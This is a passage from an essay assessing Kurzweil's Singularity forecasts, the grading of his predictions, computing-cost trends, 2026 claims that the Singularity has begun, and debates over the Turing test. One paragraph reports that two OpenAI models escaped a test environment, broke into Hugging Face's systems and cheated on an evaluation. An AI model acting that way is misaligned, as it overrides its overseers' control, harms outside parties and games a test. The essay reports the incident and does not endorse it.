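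Such a pattern would also be likely if nothing were accelerating, because people remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list will be crowded near the present. Someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue more generally that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, and the choice of milestones is a clear example.

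Modis nevertheless thought he could get a forecast from the list. He assumed that the most important milestones were all equally important, and defined importance as the change an event brings multiplied by the time until the next one. That made the change inversely proportional to the gap between milestones, so he could fit a curve to it. An exponential curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and within a year after that there would be an infinite amount of change. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

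Taken literally, the exponential gives a Singularity about twenty years before Kurzweil's date. Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that none of the five milestones it predicted had appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came fourteen years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than his own S-curve predicted. He has since refitted the S-curve, dropping everything before the domestication of fire and adding 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

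Historical milestones are too subjective for either man to date anything with them. But this objection has a limited effect on Kurzweil's case, because he uses the milestone charts to argue that acceleration is a general law and calculates 2029 and 2045 from the price of computing.

### Hardware and intelligence

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, thought AI might well succeed, but he argued in *Kurzweil's Argument for the Success of AI* (2006) that hardware trends don't show when it will. Researchers did not know what program to run on the faster machines, so a forecast of how much computing $1,000 will buy was not enough to predict when machines would become intelligent.

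The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had objected along the same lines that software remains unwieldy and brittle however fast the hardware gets. Kurzweil agreed that the problem was important, but replied that he had a specific plan to reverse-engineer the human brain and did not expect the software to simply turn up.

He also argued that software improves as quickly as hardware. In his reply to Modis, he cited an example from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. In 1988, a certain production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of the day. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

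The example shows that algorithms can improve enormously, but it doesn't quite answer McDermott. Researchers in 1988 already had a method that solved the planning problem, and they could measure each improvement by the time it saved. In 2006, nobody had even a slow method for achieving general intelligence that they could improve in the same way.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was a harsher critic. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, because the sound ideas and the rubbish were so hard to separate. He never thought machine intelligence was impossible in principle, but he had spent his career studying how people form concepts and draw analogies, and he thought machines were so far from doing the same that there was no need to worry.

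Hofstadter changed his mind in 2023. In a podcast interview that summer, he said that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse humans soon. Programs had beaten people at chess and Go, then learned to translate, and now they answered difficult questions in ordinary language. The design of the new systems also surprised him. He had long held that thinking depends on loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back on itself, but a language model produces each word by passing information through its layers in one direction.

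Hofstadter's concession is striking because he had every reason to resist it. It shows that his earlier confidence was a poor basis for a forecast. He had judged how far off human-level AI was by how mysterious thinking seemed, but researchers made a good part of the progress toward it without explaining how thinking works. The concession doesn't vindicate Kurzweil's calculation, though, because Hofstadter was reacting to what the programs could do, not to a trend in computer prices.

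The brain-science objections in general no longer count for much against 2029. Allen, Greaves and Myers all argued that scientists would not understand the brain in time. They may well have been right, but engineers trained large networks on human writing instead. Kurzweil's preferred method was wrong too, but he was right that the lack of cheap computing was the main thing holding the field back.

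McDermott's objection still holds in a weaker form. Researchers now know a way to turn computing power into ability, but they have no theory for calculating how much a given ability requires, so the evidence for any date has to come from what the systems do.

The objections to the 2045 date still have most of their force. Merging brains with computers would require neuroscience, and a network trained on text is no substitute for it. Engineers would have to know which signals to read, which to send and how living tissue would respond, and the brain may be as hard to understand as Allen and Greaves thought. AI might speed up this research a great deal, but human-level machines would have to come first, leaving about sixteen years for the science, the surgery and the clinical trials.

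### Tests for an economic singularity

If computing will transform society, the change should eventually show up in economic statistics. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's case for machines that outstrip human reasoning. He republished the review in Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012).

Quiggin (2005) explained in a companion post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, why fast progress in one industry may or may not spread to the whole economy. Communications had improved by 4 or 5% a year for decades, but around 1990 the rate jumped to 70% for anything that could be digitised. Growth at that rate across the economy would multiply output by fourteen in five years. Quiggin wrote that even a few years of it would "make most current economic calculations irrelevant".

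Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computation and spend 41% more on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy therefore grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

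An industry's share of the economy matters because overall growth is roughly the average of each industry's growth, weighted by size. An industry that grows 70% a year adds 1.4 percentage points to national growth if it makes up 2% of the economy, and 35 points if it makes up half. Quiggin's knife-edge is an elasticity of one. In the long run, growth explodes if the elasticity is slightly higher, while a slightly lower one leaves the economy dominated by whatever improves slowly, such as haircuts and nursing.

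William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, turned the same idea into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He modelled two ways cheap computing could make growth accelerate. Consumers might shift their spending towards information goods, as in Quiggin's argument, or businesses might replace workers with computers so easily that machines ended up doing nearly all the work. In the second case, growth would keep speeding up because machines, unlike workers, can be built without limit.

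Each possibility should show up in the data long before the explosion. Nordhaus tested for seven such signs, mostly with US figures. For example, he asked whether spending was shifting towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether capital was growing faster than output, and whether more of national income was going to the owners of capital. Five tests came out negative. The two positive signs were slow rises in capital's share of income and in information technology's share of the capital stock. When Nordhaus extrapolated these trends, the acceleration was still about a century away.

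Later figures also show no take-off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found only two years from 2002 to 2024 in which US growth exceeded 3.5%: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Kurzweil acknowledges a "productivity puzzle" in *The Singularity Is Nearer* and explains it by arguing that official statistics miss much of what digital technology provides. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map and an encyclopaedia, and people get many of its services free, so the gain hardly appears in national output. Economists accept that this happens, but it is only a limited defence of the 2045 date, because explosive growth would also have to appear in houses, food, energy and medical care, which the statistics do count.

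The better reply to Nordhaus follows from his own model. He estimated how easily computers replace other inputs using data from decades when computers were tools that people operated. A machine that could do most jobs by itself would be a much closer substitute for a worker, so his estimate of this elasticity would no longer apply. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, the tests could stay negative almost until then and fail to predict what follows. Their early signs are also faint, because an elasticity just above one changes the shares very slowly at first. A forecaster would find this change as hard to see as the bend in an S-curve.

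Nordhaus's measures would let others use national accounts to check claims that the Singularity has already begun, whatever definition the speaker had in mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and academics in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed. The measures have no bearing on the Turing test, which a machine could pass without adding anything to economic output.

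## How the forecasts have fared up to 2026

It is too early to judge Kurzweil's two main predictions, which are for 2029 and 2045. But he also made well over two hundred predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and graders have checked them. There are also two more decades of data on the price of computing, which he used to derive both dates. Since January 2026, several technology executives have said that the Singularity has already begun, which would make his 2045 date far too late.

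### Who graded the predictions, and how

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers have often repeated the 86% figure, which combines the first two groups (127 of 147).

By "essentially correct" Kurzweil meant that a prediction would probably come true within a year or two. He argued that he had made the book's predictions by decade, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. One example was a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations per second, which he had predicted for 2009 and IBM was building for 2012. He applied the same reasoning to the Turing test. If a machine passed in 2033, four years after his predicted date of 2029, he would lose his bet with Kapor, but he thought his vision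 of the future would still be "essentially correct".

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent grading and published the results as *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each took the statements in a different random order and rated them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The nine made 531 ratings in total; one volunteer rated all 172 statements and another only ten. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, made 204 ratings but could choose which statements to rate.

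In 2020, Armstrong did the same for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time, 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings across 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers rated every statement.

| Predictions for | Graded by | Statements | Favourable | In between | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
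| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172, less one omitted by mistake | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

The middle column holds Kurzweil's "partially correct" and the volunteers' "cannot decide". For 2019, about half of all the ratings were a flat "false".

The graders who arrived at 86% and 42% differed mainly in how they treated vague wording. Kurzweil usually chose the reading that made him right. Armstrong told his volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone in 1999 who believed the prediction could have profited from it. Lateness doesn't explain the gap, because Armstrong's instructions, printed in full in *Assessing Kurzweil*, also gave the 2009 predictions two extra years.

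Scores also depend on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for partial hits. The nine volunteers' ratings for 2009 give Kurzweil 27% if only "true" counts, about 35% with half credit for "weakly true", and 42% with full credit. All of these scores are well below 86%. Kurzweil's lower score doesn't make him the worse forecaster, however, because he was predicting ten and twenty years ahead, while the State of AI Report predicts only one year ahead.

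Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought that even 30% was much better than chance, since a specific prediction can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. That seems plausible, but nobody has a proper baseline, such as a set of predictions that other informed people made in 1999 about the same things. Many of Kurzweil's predictions also depend on one another. If computers get cheaper and smaller, a dozen statements about portable computers come true together, and counting them separately makes the record look better supported than it is.

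Dan Luu, a programmer who compared the records of several well-known futurists in 2022, gave Kurzweil a much lower score. He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure, and found 7% of them accurate.

### One prediction, four scores

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cables would be "disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless.

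Kurzweil marked this prediction correct, arguing that Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading and that he had never said the cables would be gone. On that reading, the prediction's first sentence would be true even if only a few cables had gone. Armstrong, who drew the same prediction among his first ten, noted that his office was full of cables but that wireless parts had become more common, and rated it "weakly true". Others who graded the ten were less generous. One marked it false because wired mice, printers and displays were still more common than wireless ones. Another went through the list device by device and found Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the rest.

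The facts are largely undisputed, but the score depends on how the prediction is graded. A grader who reads it as Kurzweil does gives it 100%. A grader who splits it into two claims, one that a trend was under way and one about how components communicate, could mark one true and the other false, for a score of 50%. Scoring each of the five devices separately gives 20%, and requiring the whole prediction to be right gives zero.

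Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also raise Kurzweil's score. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers had to rate these as two statements and marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil earned a point for predicting that local roads would not change.

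Kurzweil was also generous in marking predictions "partially correct". He gave that mark to his prediction that people would create most text by dictating to a computer, because a dictation app had become popular in December 2009, even though nearly everyone still typed. Armstrong marked it false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* raises the same problem with his line "By 2010 computers will disappear", which could mean almost anything from smartphones to computers too small to see.

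Without agreed terms, the Turing test prediction will leave a grader in 2029 with the same choice of answers.

### Where he went wrong

The volunteers who graded the predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on five statements, all about virtual reality or telepresence, and rated them false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. One of the two statements with the best ratings was that a human underclass would still exist. The other, which was far from obvious in 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a political problem.

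A reader who commented on Armstrong's results said that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but that his predictions about software were much better. Carbon nanotube computer chips, for example, were nowhere in sight by 2020, whereas machine translation and speech recognition had recently become good enough for everyday use. If this pattern holds, the 2029 date is more likely to be right than the 2045 one, because passing the Turing test is a software problem, while connecting brains to the cloud needs new hardware inside living people.

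Some of Kurzweil's predictions were wrong only about the date. He expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019, which happened a year later because of the pandemic, not new technology. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039 to see whether Kurzweil's predictions are about ten years early or whether things take twice as long as he expects. If they take twice as long, the Turing test prediction he made in 1999 for 2029 would come true in 2059. AI progress since 2020 makes that date look unlikely.

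Luu thinks Kurzweil's errors come from assuming exponential growth almost everywhere and then rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil later moved that prediction to 2029. His two main dates, though, depend on a computing curve with far better data behind it.

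### The price of computing since 2005

Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on computing price-performance doubling ever faster than the yearly rate he reported in 2001. In a Computer History Museum interview (Spicer, 2009, *Ray Kurzweil Interview*), he said that a dollar bought a billion times more computation than when he was a student, and that another billionfold gain would follow within 25 years. A billionfold gain is 30 doublings, so he expected a doubling about every ten months.

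Kurzweil has since reported slower growth in computing power per dollar. *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives a doubling time of sixteen months. By his figures, $1,000 bought a little over 10⁹ calculations per second in 2005 and about 5 × 10¹³ by the time of the 2024 book, or one doubling roughly every fifteen months. The doubling time has not shrunk as his "double" exponential requires.

Other people have measured even slower growth in computing power per dollar. AI Impacts found that it had risen tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century, doubling roughly every fourteen months. But for the years after about 2008, it estimated that a tenfold rise was taking 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. The research group Epoch AI found a doubling time of about two and a half years across 470 models of graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train neural networks,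 sold between 2006 and 2021. Its later figure for AI chips, a gain of around 30% a year, is almost the same.

Kurzweil's rate is faster partly because he follows whichever machine offers the most calculations for the money, while Epoch AI's 2022 estimate compares similar chips doing the same kind of arithmetic. His curve moves from personal computers to graphics processors to chips built only for AI, with a jump at each switch. AI chips also use less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for neural networks and allows many more calculations per second. Kurzweil's choice is reasonable, since his theory is that new technologies replace old ones. But the gains from lowering precision are limited, because it can be lowered only so far.

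The difference greatly affects the dates. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 should buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and has to buy 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. The table starts from 5 × 10¹³ in 2024.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ in | $1,000 buys 10²⁶ in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Kurzweil's 2009 forecast | 2033 | 2058 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's 2024 book | 2039 | 2079 |
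| 30 months | Epoch AI's measurements | 2051 | 2126 |

If the brain needs only 10¹⁴ calculations per second, as Kurzweil now thinks, the final target falls to 10²⁴. The three dates in the last column then move about 6, 9 and 17 years earlier, but all still fall after 2045. Reaching this lower target by 2045 would require a doubling every seven and a half months from 2024 onwards.

His hardware predictions for particular years were also too early. He predicted that in 2019 a computer costing about $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations per second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compared this with a high-end Apple desktop and found it about a thousand times too slow. Apple desktops are a poor choice for this comparison because graphics cards gave much more computing for the money, but even graphics cards would only have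 narrowed the gap.

In 2010, Kurzweil was still describing the growth in price-performance as "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential, judging by the shape of the curve rather than by what was producing it. Luu, who followed the chip industry's technical roadmaps at the time, argues that anyone who talked to its engineers would have known better. Chips briefly improved faster than Moore's law because manufacturers were racing to beat a published schedule, but engineers widely expected this to stop. They also expected that smaller transistors would no longer bring the same gains in speed, and undergraduates were learning this in class.

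### Cheaper chips, more money or better algorithms

AI advanced greatly over the same period, so much of the progress must have come from something other than chip prices. Three of Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough breakdown of the causes.

The computing that developers use to train a leading model grew four- or fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year. A 30% yearly improvement in price-performance accounts for about 0.4 of those, and the other 1.6 came from buying more chips, running them for longer and using them more efficiently. Better algorithms also halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which has the same effect as another 1.5 doublings a year.

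That makes about 3.5 doublings a year in all. Cheaper computing accounts for roughly a ninth of them, and the rest is split about equally between algorithms and spending (with longer training runs). The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months per doubling, but no value in that range would make cheaper computing the main cause.

This counts only partly against Kurzweil, because nobody had reason to spend billions of dollars on large networks until falling prices had made them affordable to train. But when he calculated the 2045 date, he assumed that world spending on computing would stay at a trillion dollars a year from about 2030, and that all further growth in computing power would come from falling prices. So far, increased spending has contributed much more to that kind of growth than he allowed for.

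Higher spending can't sustain the growth in computing power for very long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is close to the pace that Kurzweil's 2045 date requires, and it tracks the relevant quantity, the machine capacity added each year. But if the price of computing improves by only 30% a year, buyers must nearly double their spending every year to maintain that pace. Starting from a trillion dollars, spending that doubled annually would exceed the output of the world economy in about seven years. After that, growth would have to come from prices again, unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

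### Most forecasters expected too little

Kurzweil has long said that people underestimate AI because they expect progress to be linear. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and the results largely support this claim.

The public and the superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions on other subjects) were too cautious and had the largest errors. AI experts were also too cautious but came closer, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd also scored his own forecasts, which had been more optimistic than most. He had predicted that AI would solve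 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but by September the best models were solving 94%.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked people to predict scores on several AI tests for the end of 2025. The median forecasts were nearly exact on two of them. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and the best system reached 82%. So people who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey could predict progress a year ahead fairly well, at least in 2025. But the clear errors were underestimates, as Todd describes.

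This makes Kurzweil's 2029 date more plausible. He named that year in 1999 and kept it through two decades in which many experts thought human-level AI was much further away. If most people's forecasts are too cautious, the fact that most people once found his date absurd is little evidence against it.

Kurzweil's method gains much less support. Todd scored forecasts over a year and a half, mostly on revenue and test results, and none of the forecasters were extrapolating the price of computing. AI advanced faster than most people expected, while computing got cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected. If a machine reaches human level in 2029, he will have been right about the year, but company spending will have made up for hardware being more expensive than he predicted, and he could not have derived that spending from his price curve. Company leaders, whose jobs encourage optimism, also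 scored well in Todd's exercise, as almost any optimist would have during eighteen months of unusually fast progress.

### The claim that the Singularity has already begun

Some people in the industry now think Kurzweil was too cautious about the second date. Kahn (2026) collected their statements for *Fortune* in *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman said the same on a podcast in July. In August the founders of the online payments company Stripe told their investors that it had started on 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more careful and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

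They did not all mean the same thing.

Altman's remarks appeared a few days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant the point at which AI can improve itself. Altman said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without taking it very seriously. He sees the singularity as gradual, and had argued in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that each new ability would soon come to seem routine. Musk repeated his claim in July, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face break-in, so he too seems to have been thinking of what the models could do.

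Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, were talking about business when they used the term "singularity" in a letter, which Primack and Lawler (2026) first reported in *Scoop* for Axios on 19 August. They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to the Taiwanese news report *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026), the company defined it as a major turning point in long-term trends, such as a marked rise in the rate at which people start companies. *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the letter cited the growing use of AI.

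Stripe had figures to support this:

- The number of companies incorporating through Atlas, its service for setting up a US firm, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the largest jump in its history.
- The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 newcomer had at the same stage.
- Stripe's own revenue rose 41% in the first half of the year, and its free cash flow 43%.

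These are large changes, and they coincide with AI tools that let one person do work that used to need several employees. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, which found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones. That supports the Collisons' view that something new is happening to small businesses, but it is much weaker evidence of a Singularity. Stripe's customers are mostly online businesses, including many AI companies, so a boom in AI start-ups would show up in Stripe's data long before it affected the economy as a whole. Nordhaus also did not include sign-ups at a payment company among the signs he tested for.

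The founders also had something to gain from invoking the Singularity, which they used to explain why Stripe would not sell shares to the public. They argued that a private company could respond more flexibly. 林 reports that the technology site The Decoder suggested this might be a pretext. Staying private spares the company some regulation, keeps its accounts confidential and leaves the founders in control. Stripe had also just bought OpenRouter, a firm that directs customers' requests to different AI models.

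Clark's claim is the most precise. He quoted Vinge and defined the Singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that humans struggle to keep up. Mathematics is a good candidate for a field that meets this definition. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous in the field. Kahn writes that mathematicians will need months and perhaps years to work through the proofs, so humans are struggling to keep up in that field. Most sciences also need experiments, which take time no matter how quickly a model can think of them.

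Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, objected to Altman's claim. He told *Fortune* in July that losing control of an AI would be only one part of a singularity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and in the Hugging Face incident "that didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Academics at the University of Sydney also rejected Altman's claim.

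Jackson's conditions are stricter than Vinge's. Vinge required an intelligence greater than any human's and a pace of change that humans could not foresee, but an obedient machine could bring about both. Jackson's objection works better against Musk and Altman than against Clark. Musk and Altman spoke just after the break-in, and some listeners thought they were drawing on it, whereas Clark was talking about the speed of research. Altman's gradual version is also hard to disprove. If the Singularity can begin while people are still in charge and daily life feels normal, any new ability can count as a sign of it.

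Vinge's meaning fits most of these claims reasonably well. The speakers describe machines that outdo people and change that is becoming hard to follow or predict, and 2026 falls within the period from 2005 to 2030 that Vinge gave in 1993. The Collisons are an exception because they describe a sharp rise in the number of new companies, with no superhuman mind behind it. That is closer to the ordinary acceleration that Vinge attributed to von Neumann and distinguished from his own idea.

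None of these claims fits Kurzweil's meaning, because nobody claimed that humans had begun to merge with machines. Musk and Altman have both said that people may eventually have to merge with machines to keep control of superintelligent systems. Kurzweil doesn't expect the first connections between brains and the cloud until the 2030s.

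## Whether passing the test would show intelligence

Kurzweil gives a single date for the Turing test and human-level AI, which assumes that no machine could pass a properly run test without matching human intelligence. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether a machine with no intelligence could pass. Almost all of them accept that an intelligent machine could fail, for instance because its style revealed that it was a machine.

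In most of this debate, "intelligence" means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else, as the philosopher Ned Block explained in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Kurzweil needs a stronger conclusion, since a machine could think to some degree and still be far less capable than a person.

### The case for the test

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with his game, and called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, cites a difficulty that the philosopher James Moor raised in 1976. If the original question is meaningless, nobody can say whether the game is a good substitute for it, yet people care about the game only because it seems to reveal something about thinking. Turing partly admitted this when he wrote that he couldn't abandon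 the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether the replacement was appropriate.

Turing's best argument for the test is his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can be sure that other people think either, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts. People instead adopt a "polite convention that everyone thinks" and judge one another by what they say.

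Turing then pointed out that examiners already use a version of his test, the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine replies that "spring" wouldn't scan. A winter's day would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could consistently answer like this.

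The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the point in a 1984 lecture, *Can Machines Think?* He argued that a few questions can test an enormous amount of knowledge, because ordinary conversation relies on so much that goes unsaid. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes "they" from the council to the demonstrators, and a reader needs to know something about both to see that. A judge can invent any number of such questions on any subject, so a machine can't prepare for them one at a time. Dennett defied anyone to improve on the test, concluding that nothing could pass it without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

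Dennett's argument depends on the judge asking hard questions, since five minutes of chat about the weather tests very little. Language models now easily resolve sentences like Winograd's, which Dennett used as his example. Someone who agrees with Dennett can conclude that the models have acquired the relevant knowledge of the world, while a sceptic can conclude that the sentences were never as good a test as they seemed.

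According to Shieber, people who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can pretend to have one by coughing and staying in bed. People who accept the test, he says, think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If someone has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that he is only pretending to be fluent.

### Gonçalves's defence

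Bernardo Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies to six common criticisms:

- The test encourages deception.
- Turing overestimated people, who are easy to fool.
- The test is a poor benchmark for AI.
- Turing's 1950 paper is unserious or contradicts itself.
- Imitating humans is a bad goal for AI and harms society.
- A pass teaches nothing about AI.

Gonçalves traces most of these to Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". Weizenbaum wanted to see how simple a program could be and still appear intelligent, whereas Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to converse competently.

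Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment. Turing kept changing the players, who include a man, a woman and a machine, because he was illustrating the mathematical result that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. On this reading, the missing details are not a flaw, because Turing wasn't designing a contest. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took the test as a definition of the field's goal and never planned to run it. Gonçalves also denies that Turing contradicted himself by calling the original question meaningless and then discussing it at length. Turing answered each objection by asking how a machine would do in the game, so he never had to define thinking.

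Gonçalves's reply about deception is less convincing. He argues that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. In a 1951 lecture, Turing did say that arranging a machine's education to build in a planned result would be "a gross form of cheating". But in the 1950 paper, he describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes. Gonçalves's condition would also mean that the conversation was no longer enough by itself, because someone would have to look into the machine's history to find out how it came to give its answers.

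On the last criticism, Gonçalves credits machines that pass with two discoveries. The first is that some abilities improve markedly once a model has enough data and computing power, much as Turing speculated when he compared minds to an atomic pile above its critical size. The second is that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without anyone writing down the rules. Gonçalves asks who would have said beforehand that using language required no intelligence, which is a fair question for people who changed their minds afterwards. But researchers made both discoveries by building language models, and both would still be true if nobody had ever run a Turing test.

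### The claim that machines already have general intelligence

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks work in philosophy, Mikhail Belkin in machine learning and Leon Bergen in linguistics. They began with Turing, which could suggest that their case rests on machines passing his test.

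The comment's argument rests very little on the Turing test. According to Erika Johnson's account for the writers' university, the comment rejects a single decisive test and sets out three tiers of evidence. The lowest, called the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The comment concludes that the best models had reached the first two tiers. The mathematics problems that OpenAI's unreleased model solved later that year are good candidates for the third.

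"Adequate conversation" is also a lower standard than Turing's, because a machine can converse well and still be obviously a machine. The argument would therefore hold even if every model failed a strict Turing test.

Much of the comment is about what general intelligence doesn't require. A general intelligence can make mistakes, since people have false memories and biases. It can lack control of a body, as Stephen Hawking nearly did when he worked through text and synthesised speech. It doesn't have to master every field, because no person has. Chen and his colleagues conclude that if individual people count as generally intelligent, so do the models.

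*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects to the question more than to the answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" that people wrongly treat as one thing, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. It also criticizes the comment for sliding from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use for something superhuman. Both points matter for Kurzweil's forecast. If AI acquires these abilities in different years, there is no single date by which to judge the prediction of "human-level AI by 2029".

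### Block's lookup table

Ned Block raised the most important objection to the idea that passing the test is enough to show intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine a machine that has every possible conversation stored in advance.

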